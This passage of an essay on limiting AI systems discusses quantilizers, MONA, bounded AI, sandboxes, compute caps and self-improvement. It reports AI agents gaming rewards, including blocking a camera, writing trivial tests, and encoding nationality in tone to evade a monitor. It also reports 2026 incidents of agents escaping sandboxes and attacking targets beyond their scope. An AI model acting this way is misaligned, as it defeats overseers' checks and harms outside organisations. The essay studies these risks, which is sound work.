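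Here *p* is the base probability and *P* is the quantilizer's. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base's. If ordinary traders have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

The proof requires no knowledge of what *c* is, so the bound covers kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. This is the best argument for quantilizers. *When to use quantilization* explains why one might rely on human behaviour. People who specify a goal may forget to mention some failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

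The three answers from the earlier example show the effect of different values of *q*:

| *q* | Chance of answer C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less (maximisation) | 100% | 0.40 |

A moderate preference for high-scoring options can work better than always taking the top-scoring one or ignoring the scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this pattern in robot-control models. A model proposed 75 candidate actions and an imperfect verifier scored them. Under one kind of verifier error, always taking the top-scoring candidate completed 48.7 per cent of tasks safely. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised this to 53.0 per cent and cut safety violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. With no selection, the model completed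 43.8 per cent safely, and a very weak preference for high scores lost most of the gain. The researchers call the method a modest mitigation because no single setting was best for every kind of error.

A weaker search also doesn't improve the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need a limit on the pressure and a more reliable reward signal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes one way to improve the signal, by lowering the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's usual ones. This would count against answer C, but only if the measure of unfamiliarity rates C as unusual.

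### What the guarantee costs

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 performs roughly like the best of a hundred attempts by whoever supplied the base distribution, which is enough for some tasks. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a quantilizing agent would probably give up only about 20 per cent of its observed reward and could then choose at random from a wide range of winning strategies.

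The best of a hundred attempts by human researchers might still not include a cure for cancer. If the base distribution would produce the cure once in a billion attempts, *q* has to be about one in a billion, and the bound then allows a one-in-a-million risk to rise to certainty. Selecting more strongly makes extraordinary plans available but weakens the guarantee. Heavy-tailed error makes this tradeoff worse. Keeping the top fraction *q* amounts to keeping every plan above a threshold, so for a very small *q* the system could accept a much larger risk and get only average plans.

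The guarantee also weakens over many steps, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires a particular combination of actions, which ordinary behaviour would produce once in a million times. If the system quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.01, the upper bound on the disaster's probability grows by a factor of 100 at every step. After two steps it is one in a hundred, and after three it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Even with *q* = 0.5, the bound reaches 1 after twenty steps. If each step caused harm independently of the others, the total expected harm would stay within 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour, but designers can't assume this about harms they have not identified.

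In one thought experiment, a trading system decides every minute whether to buy or sell a single share. Another computer happens to record the decisions as ones and zeros, and after a million decisions it runs the record as a program. Ordinary traders would make each of these decisions about half the time, so no single decision looks unusual, yet together they could form a dangerous program. The case is far-fetched, but it shows why examining steps one at a time can miss a harm that comes from their combination. A system could avoid this by quantilizing its entire plan at once, but designers would then need a realistic base distribution of entire plans.

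The base distribution can cause problems even when a quantilizer takes only a single action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends its formal results to quantilizers, showing that they too can seek power for most goals they could have. Those results use a base in which every outcome is equally likely. A base of ordinary human behaviour should be safer because people rarely try to seize power, but a model that predicts people very accurately may assign almost all the probability to one action, leaving the quantilizer little to choose from. There is also no established way to train a quantilizer. A contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls this an open problem.

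### Short horizons and approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider quantilizers hard to tune. In *MONA*, they instead limit how far ahead training teaches an agent to plan. They are concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and especially with hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action to maximize the total reward that follows, so the agent can learn to take an early step only because it corrupts a later evaluation.

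MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which has two parts:

*r*<sub>MONA</sub> = *r*<sub>I</sub> + *r*<sub>A</sub>

The first part is the immediate reward, and the second is approval from an overseer, who predicts how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

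In the simplest of the three MONA experiments, an agent on a grid has to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. There are two boxes, so the agent can use one to block the camera and then push both into the hole, for nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 points for blocking the camera and earns no approval for it, and it pushed only one box into the hole, as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports reproducing this difference with the published code.

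The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, it wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic rater checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its training score was high, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA had a lower training score but wrote better code.

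In the other experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The MONA model achieved about the best score possible without information about nationality.

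Both models received the same feedback in each experiment, so MONA's advantage did not depend on anyone detecting the hack. This matters because people may not recognise a superintelligence's tricks. The advantage does depend on the overseer approving actions based on a prediction of how well they will turn out. An overseer who waits to see the results and rewards good ones gives the agent a reason to make the results look good. The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a second, fixed model did with the loan summary.

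MONA does not protect against a hack that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The model also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues say that the steps must be small enough that none could do unacceptable harm, and that nobody knows how small this would be for a strongly superhuman system. Even a single message would be too large a step if it could persuade an operator to remove a safeguard.

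The method also limits performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert players but proved to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand. MONA can improve on an expert's own play, since judging a move is often easier than finding it, but it gives up strategies that nobody can recognise as good. In Go, this would only weaken the system's play, because the rules define winning perfectly. In medicine or politics, an incomprehensible plan with a high score might be brilliant or might exploit an error in the score, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

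Their argument is also about incentives and offers no guarantee. An agent can take the first step of a hack by accident, or have goals that didn't come from this training. Lengthening the horizon also has unpredictable effects. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

### Will a mild system stay mild?

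A system that pursues its own goal gently may still build another system that does not. For a satisficer, writing a program that maximises the goal is an acceptable plan and may be an easy one. A quantilizer has some protection if its base distribution rarely includes such an act. But a quantilizer that imitates AI engineers gets little protection, because building more capable systems is their job. Mild systems would therefore need separate limits on building successors.

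*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, describes a related problem with "tool AI". Like an oracle, a tool AI leaves all action to people. If it is intelligent enough and wants to achieve its users' goals, it has a strong incentive to turn itself into an agent that acts on its own. People have an incentive to let it, because such an agent is often more useful.

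Mateusz's alternative is to build AI that is powerful in one domain and too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. He conjectures that there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities, high enough to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence but below the level at which people could lose control. One of his examples is an AI laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells. It would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it would not be allowed a good understanding of human psychology or the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere.

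Mateusz points to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as already very useful without being dangerous in this way. He also notes that the language models of the time had very uneven abilities. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. AlphaFold is the better evidence because it is narrow by design, whereas the gaps in o1's abilities were accidental and, as he acknowledges, such gaps may not last.

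The conjecture is most plausible where the useful skills differ from the dangerous ones. Often they overlap, and Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the two are hard to separate. In software engineering, for example, he would deny a programming agent the ability to introduce vulnerabilities deliberately, but an agent that can find and repair a vulnerability knows most of what it needs to create one. He also excludes automating AI safety research as a whole, because people understand the field too poorly to say what a safe result would look like. Bounded AI therefore could not do the task that Good wanted to give the first ultraintelligent machine.

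A commenter on the post doubts that developers know how to make a system reason very well in one domain without also making it good at reasoning in general, and raises the familiar objection to capability control that somebody else would soon build an unbounded system. Mateusz replies that people judge the risks and benefits partly by what kinds of AI are available, so a successful bounded system might reduce the demand for an unbounded one. Demand seems more likely to fall in drug research, where a specialised system could meet most of it, than in military or commercial competition, where a small advantage in general ability may decide the outcome.

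Besides relying on the system's weak abilities, Mateusz would have a trustworthy outside party check every experiment before the laboratory assistant runs it. He also wants operators to be able to interrupt the system before its effects become unacceptable. He adds that a model must be too weak in some respects to get around these measures.

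## Can limits on access and resources be enforced from outside?

Mateusz wants people to check the laboratory assistant's experiments and to be able to interrupt it. Limits like these act from outside the system, so they don't depend on its goals or how it interprets its instructions. For example, a bank can refuse a payment whether the request comes from a thief, a confused customer or a superintelligent system.

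### Sandboxes, permissions and approvals

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The program runs on a simulated computer. When it tries to open a file or contact another machine, the request goes to separate software, which either carries it out or blocks it. Developers test AI agents in sandboxes so that the agents' mistakes don't damage anything of value.

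Like Bostrom's box, a sandbox that lets nothing out is useless. Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats it as an axiom that an agent unable to act or communicate has almost no effect on the world, even with perfect intelligence and knowledge. This applies to good effects as well as bad ones. A chemist who wants a drug design has to let the design out, and an office that wants its flights booked has to let out a payment. The safety of a useful sandbox therefore depends on how much it can let out and who checks what leaves.

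Least privilege, a principle from computer security, limits what a program can do by giving it only the access its task needs. An agent that answers customers' emails might be able to read order records and draft replies, but not issue refunds. This limit works even if the agent misunderstands a written rule against improper refunds or finds a clever argument for breaking it.

The principle also limits the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. It lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Few people would have thought to forbid it to buy live fish, but the harm was limited because the agent controlled only one vending machine.

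Least privilege is harder to apply to a general assistant. Booking travel requires access to a calendar and a bank card, while repairing software requires permission to run code. An assistant that does every job in an office needs access to nearly everything in the office, even if no single job requires much.

Some acts are too risky to leave to the agent but too useful to forbid. For these, operators can require separate authorisation from someone the agent does not control. Banks already separate duties in this way for large payments, which one employee requests and another approves. Luuk recommends adding independent identity checks, approval through a separate channel and, for the most important acts, physical keys. An agent that persuaded one employee to cooperate would still need a second employee and perhaps a physical key.

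Requiring human approval for every action does not work well. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the reviewer either approves actions without properly checking them or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each review lasts half a minute, the reviews would take about 83 hours, or the full working day of more than ten people. If only ten actions needed approval, one person could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under two hours, but someone would have to decide beforehand which ten to review.

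### Caps on computing power

Sandboxes and permissions limit what a finished system can reach, while a cap on computing power limits what developers can build and how much of it they can run. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes hard caps on the computation used to train AI systems, to keep them from becoming too powerful, and on the computation used to operate them, to keep them from running too fast.

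Aguirre would enforce the caps by law and through security features in the chips, similar to those in modern phones. He considers this practical because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so inspectors could follow the supply chain. Such a cap is attractively simple because nobody has to predict a system's behaviour or goals, and a chip can enforce its quota regardless of what program it is running.

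Computation is only a rough measure of capability, though. When researchers find a more efficient training method, the same amount of computation produces a more capable system. If efficiency doubled every year, then after five years a company could stay under a fixed cap and train a system that would once have required 32 times as much computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and to do that they would need to know about efficiency gains that companies have strong reasons to keep secret.

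Luuk doubts that limiting intelligence is the right approach. If a system improves quickly, he argues, no operator could reduce its intelligence faster than it improves, so containment has to be in place beforehand. If it improves slowly, limits on its access would also have time to take effect. This is a good argument against trying to weaken a system that is already running, but it has less force against Aguirre's caps, which legislators and chip makers would set in advance.

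Narayanan and Kapoor object instead that restricting who can build AI would concentrate power in a few companies. They worry more about people using AI for their own ends than about AI taking power for itself. They prefer resilience, meaning steps taken now to help society deal with unexpected developments later. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they defend this approach against a writer who argues that AI's emergent capabilities justify restrictions on what companies may release. They admit that there is no easy compromise between the two approaches, because spreading AI widely might strengthen society against ordinary misuse while making an uncontrollable superintelligence more likely.

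### Intelligence without power

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the best-known case that outer limits can work. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and treat it as separate from intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because of better tools and knowledge. On this view, the fear of losing control of AI involves two steps, first that growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and then that this power leads to loss of control.

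Researchers who expect superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop AI capabilities from turning into power. They therefore work on alignment, which aims to make a powerful system act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but want to stop them from turning into power. For example, an AI system that designs excellent bridges gains no power over the road network unless somebody gives it that power.

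Besides least privilege, their methods include audits before and after a system goes into use, monitoring that alerts a human when behaviour leaves the normal range, and circuit breakers that halt operations when a measurement crosses a threshold. They would also make actions reversible where possible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. Most of these methods come from industries that already manage dangerous machinery. In nuclear reactors, for example, narrow automated tools handle the reactions that are too fast for people, while people control the overall system.

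They also expect people to catch many failures as they adopt new technology. A robot that was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and that broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, would soon be sent back for repair, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings as well as its behavior, and they can use other AI systems to help.

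Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on their view that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They exclude military AI from their analysis and say they do not know what will follow the advanced systems they describe. So even if they are right about every system they discuss, we still would not know whether their methods would hold against a system that far exceeds the best human minds.

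Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they say control would be easier if this is true. But *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems beat debate champions at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier experiment. It does suggest that an approval process shouldn't rely on one person's ability to resist a good argument.

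Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, takes superintelligence more seriously but also puts external limits first. In January 2026 he criticised his industry for focusing on alignment before it had solved containment, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. By containment he means the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce those restrictions. He wrote that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely".

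A good reason for Suleyman's order is that if the limits on a system hold, its developers can discover that it has the wrong goals and try again. Without limits, they may have to get its goals right on the first attempt. But better alignment also makes containment easier, because a sandbox has much less to withstand if the program inside isn't trying to get out.

Like Mateusz, Suleyman favours systems that each work in a single domain. His example is a medical system that Microsoft says solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult diagnostic cases, where human doctors solved about 20 per cent. Such a system needs patients' records and somewhere to write its answer, but not a bank account, so least privilege barely reduces its usefulness.

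### How much does a delay slow a superintelligence?

Luuk tries to put numbers on the difference between intelligence and power. He describes an AI system by three quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Intelligence, *I*, is how well it picks out ideas worth testing, given what it already knows. Knowledge, *K*, covers the useful facts it can reach without doing new experiments or breaking into anything. Control, *C*, reflects the actions that its permissions, tools and physical access allow. He represents its competence as:

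*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

The term *IKC* is what the system achieves through discovery, *KC* is what it achieves by following known procedures, and *C* is the effect of simply being in charge. A dictator of ordinary ability who inherits an obedient state can do enormous damage with little intelligence or knowledge. Archimedes was brilliant but could not have worked out relativity, because he lacked two thousand years of later mathematics and observation.

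A system with *I* = 1, *K* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.4 has a competence of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.8. Halving its intelligence reduces this to 0.7, while halving its control reduces it to 0.4. The formula makes control more important than intelligence by design, since *C* appears in every term and *I* in only one. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and does not claim to have measured anything, so it clarifies his argument but is not evidence for it.

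He then asks how much faster an intelligent agent makes discoveries. At each step, the agent chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability *β*, it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would lead to progress, the agent chooses a productive one with probability *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. The advantage of a more intelligent agent over a less intelligent one is therefore:

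*M* = (*β*<sub>high</sub> + (1 − *β*<sub>high</sub>)*r*) ÷ (*β*<sub>low</sub> + (1 − *β*<sub>low</sub>)*r*)

Luuk gives his "superintelligent" agent a *β* of 0.9 and his "regular" agent a *β* of 0.1. When half the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing works quite well. When one in twenty is productive, it is 6.2 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become extremely rare, the advantage approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two *β* values.

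That ceiling depends on the values Luuk chose. If the weaker agent had a *β* of 0.0009, the ceiling would be 1,000. Nobody knows what values would describe a real superintelligence and the people trying to control it. The formula also assumes that every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is. This is reasonable for a clinical trial, where patients take months to recover, but a superintelligence might use one trial to answer many questions at once. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could shorten later tests, although someone would first have to build and validate them.

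To see what authorisation adds, Luuk ran a simulation with 100 real hypotheses and, in the settings shown below, nine worthless ones for each real one. An agent could test some hypotheses only after confirming others, just as engineers needed electricity before they could test a telephone. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital world and 100 in the physical world. Luuk then required authorisation for ten hypotheses that many others depended on. Testing one of these took 20 times as long as usual in the digital world and 5 times as long in the physical world. He ran each combination of agent and setting 100 times and measured how long the agent took to achieve every gain it could discover.

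| Setting | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Superintelligent agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no delays | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no delays | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the digital world, authorisation delays cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. That agent wastes little time on worthless hypotheses, so waiting makes up most of its total time. It also puts off the slow tests until it has finished the quick ones, and then has to wait. Luuk concludes that delays hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately.

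This is true of the ratio, but in absolute terms delays slowed the regular agent more, adding 56 units to its time compared with 41 for the superintelligent agent. Even with delays, the superintelligent agent finished well before a regular agent that had none. Replacing the superintelligent agent with a regular one also slowed progress more than the delays did, in both the digital and physical worlds. In the digital world, the replacement raised the time from 10.5 units to 90.3, while delays raised it to 51.5. Luuk concedes that lowering intelligence causes large delays in every setting. He prefers limits on control because, he argues, a less intelligent system is less useful and low intelligence doesn't stop a system with great control from doing harm.

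Approval is also guaranteed in the simulation, so the agent only has to wait before carrying on. A human approver can refuse, which would make a real authorisation requirement much stronger than a simulated one, provided that she can recognise which requests to refuse. If she can't, the delay gives her time but no other protection.

The largest assumption is that no amount of intelligence can bypass the delays. Luuk builds this into the simulation, so the results show how well an unbreakable gate works, but not whether people can build one. He discusses the opposing view that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence will find it. If this is right, he writes, safety based on control is ultimately futile and only alignment remains. He replies that the existence of superintelligence isn't enough to make this view true.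 The superintelligence would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to use it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on how engineers built the particular system.

Luuk admits that his case is weakest where everything happens inside computers. A system can try thousands of approaches to a software problem in the time a biologist takes to grow one culture of cells. Money transfers and changes to cloud computers can also take effect before anyone has read the alert. He proposes putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or several people in different places for the most important digital actions. He also notes that companies have a commercial reason to remove such obstacles, because their customers want agents that act at once.

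### Aguirre's case against relying on limits

Aguirre thinks control will fail if developers continue on their present course. He describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. As of early 2025, AI systems might be highly capable but narrow, general but in constant need of oversight, or autonomous within a small area. He wants developers to keep it that way by building "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three properties at a high level.

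The combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence matters because each property removes something that outside limits rely on. An autonomous system acts without waiting for approval. A general one needs wide access, so few privileges can be withheld from it. A highly intelligent one is more likely to find any remaining gaps. A chess program with superhuman intelligence but neither autonomy nor generality is safe in a sandbox. A robot vacuum cleaner is also safe there because, although it is autonomous, it has little intelligence.

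Aguirre goes further in a later essay, *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligent agents would take power away from the people who built them. The essay says that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It argues that such control over a superintelligence is essentially out of reach, because people would be up against a faster and more strategic opponent. It adds that even a system with good goals would think too quickly and deeply for human control to be meaningful, and that competition between developers would weaken their safeguards.

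The essay compares human controllers to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her growing company. In the working day she takes to make a decision, her staff do about ten weeks of work. She sees only summaries of their work, and they choose what the summaries include.

Luuk's simulation suggests a partial answer. If the company really cannot proceed without the chief executive's signature, her slowness delays the company but does not threaten her authority. Her difficulty is knowing what she is signing. Ten weeks of work by people more intelligent than she is may contain one clause that gives away the company, and she has a day to find it. A competitor whose staff need no signatures will be fifty days ahead, so her shareholders will ask why she insists on signing everything.

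Aguirre says one technical path to controlled superintelligence might exist, in which developers would build formally verified systems with extreme care and make them more capable in small steps. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend it, and note that programmers already use it to check code written by AI. A proof can rule out whole classes of error, including errors nobody has thought to test for. But it covers only what the specification says, so a correct program can still enforce an incomplete rule. It also doesn't cover human mistakes outside the program, such as an employee connecting the wrong cable.

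*Control Inversion* argues about superintelligence in general, which some writers who share Aguirre's worries find too sweeping. *Option control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent. The post calls this "worryingly plausible" but not fully obvious, and recommends continuing to study ways of limiting an AI's options. This seems logically right, though the post's author would presumably still want other protections.

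### What failed in 2026

Limits enforced from outside failed several times in 2026, at companies with strong reasons to maintain them. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of how well they could hack. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

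Isolation failed, and so did monitoring. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

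Two further cases concern what a model does when nothing outside it enforces the limit. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's protective filters for hacking switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

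None of these cases was a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because the companies could still stop their agents. Most occurred in hacking tests, where attacking something was part of the task, so they are weaker evidence of how an agent that books flights would behave. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that poorly controlled AI will make little business sense, because a company held back a product that did not stay within its limits.

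Their argument is weaker on the quality of the limits. Sandboxing is an old technique, and the companies using it were among the best-informed in the world about what their models could do, yet the sandboxes failed. Hugging Face and the organisations in the Anthropic cases bore the consequences, though they had not agreed to take part in any test.

### Do the faults run out?

A misconfigured test is easy to repair once somebody knows about it. If the sandbox stayed the same and its owners kept looking for faults, they could expect to find fewer each year. A small sandbox with few openings might eventually have no serious faults, and formal verification could speed this up. This is the best reason to think the failures of 2026 belong to an early, careless period.

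AI companies keep adding tools, services and tests to their sandboxes, and each change can introduce a fault. Suppose a company runs 1,000 test environments and configures 999 of them perfectly. An engineer who inspects ten at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Agents that work in all 1,000, and search for ways to raise their scores, will sooner or later reach the faulty one. One mistake copied into many environments would be worse, since it could defeat several safeguards at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

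A newer model may easily find a gap that older models never found, so a sandbox's good record with older models is weak evidence that it will contain newer ones. The increase from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent in the UK institute's simulation fits this concern, although a comparison of two models can't show that capability caused it. The models were also tested with the filters off, so the figures indicate how often outer limits might be needed, not how often they would fail.

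Legal limits face a similar difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act rests on the unstated assumptions that people can set meaningful bounds on a system when they deploy it, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Both assumptions are harder to defend for agents that plan, adapt and use new tools. An inspector who approves an agent's permissions may know little about what it can reach months later.

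We also don't know how many faults there have been. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the Act's duty to report incidents has important limitations and that cases like the Hugging Face one could go unreported. It points to two incidents that came to light after that case: one in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and one in June, when an Australian government health portal was breached. Engineers in other industries count faults over time to judge whether they are running out. Without reliable reports, a year with few known failures could mean better sandboxes or fewer disclosures.

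For a superintelligence, the count of faults that could lead to irreversible harm would have to reach zero before the system started looking for them. Luuk is right that nobody has shown this to be impossible for a particular design. The designs most likely to achieve it have few openings, physical checks on important acts and software that rarely changes. Companies, however, currently compete to sell agents with wide access and quick responses, and they replace the models inside them every few months.

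## Can a system's improvement of itself be limited?

Even a good sandbox becomes less reliable if the system inside it keeps getting more capable, and an AI that helps design AI could make that happen quickly. Developers could try to cap how fast or how far the system improves. They would also need their limits on one system, such as a ban on contacting outside machines, to hold for the successor it designs. A cap on speed does not ensure this, because a limit can still be lost over a slow series of successors.

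### Does a limit pass to the successor?

Suppose an AI system acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. No real system works this way, but it makes a useful best case, since it would be more trustworthy than anything developers can now build. The system is deciding whether to switch on a successor that is more capable and follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the point of the successor is to find actions that the present system would not think of. It needs a general argument:

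1. The successor will act only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* that the system cannot establish the second step. Call the axioms and rules of proof that both systems use *T*, and write □*φ* for "*T* proves *φ*". The second step then requires *T* to prove □*φ* → *φ* for every statement *φ* about safety. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out:

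If *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* proves *φ*.

In other words, *T* can vouch for its own proof of a statement only if it already proves that statement. If *T* could vouch for its proofs of everything, it would also prove that 0 = 1, and from there it could prove that any action at all is safe. (Putting "0 = 1" in place of *φ* gives Gödel's better-known result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.)

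The system can still trust a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, provided that *T* proves those axioms sound. The successor may be faster and better at finding proofs, but its own successor must reason from even weaker axioms. A chain of ten designs therefore has to start ten levels up in axiom strength, and the last system in the chain cannot approve a successor this way.

A system might still be able to improve itself, and its successor might still be safe. But a system that required proof would not build its equal, so one that did build its equal would have to accept less than proof and go ahead without a guarantee.

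Giving a system more trust in itself can cause a different failure, the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, a system has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. On Monday it reasons that it doesn't need to press the button because its successor will make sure that this happens. The successor reasons the same way on Tuesday, as does every later successor, so nobody ever presses the button.

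The most substantial later progress came from replacing proof with probability. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps refining them. They proved that it learns, roughly speaking, to trust its own later probabilities. This avoids Löb's theorem because that trust falls short of certainty. However, the procedure needs an impractical amount of computation, and the result covers only a reasoner's beliefs about its own future beliefs. Researchers still lack a comparable result for a system that acts in the world and designs something unlike itself.

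The obstacle arises only when the case for safety depends on the successor's own reasoning. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by passing the successor's outputs through a small, separate program that blocks forbidden ones. They can verify that program in the ordinary way, and the result holds whatever system produces the outputs. For example, a new chess engine that plays through the old move checker still cannot make an illegal move. Limits on actions are therefore easier to pass on to a successor than goals, which supports Luuk's preference for limiting access instead of intelligence. This advantage disappears if the system also designs its successor's sandbox.

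Developers of current language models do not rely on proofs of this kind. They train limits into each new model and then test whether the training worked. If a limit had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each change of model, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten changes. People can correct losses as they occur, but only if they have time to examine each model before it helps to build the next. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would matter much more if those systems could fully build their successors.

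### How much does AI speed up AI research?

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. The month before, Anthropic had agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so the finding is better evidence than a company's account of its own progress.

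Anthropic also publishes its own index. In September, the company reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude had done that 26 per cent instantly and helped with nothing else, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's figure is higher, so either AI also saves a good deal of time on work that people lead, or the share it leads has grown since August.

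Good's intelligence explosion requires every new model to shorten the next development cycle further, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A single doubling of speed does not meet this condition. If AI halves the time needed to develop a model and then helps no further, a four-month cycle becomes a two-month cycle and stays there.
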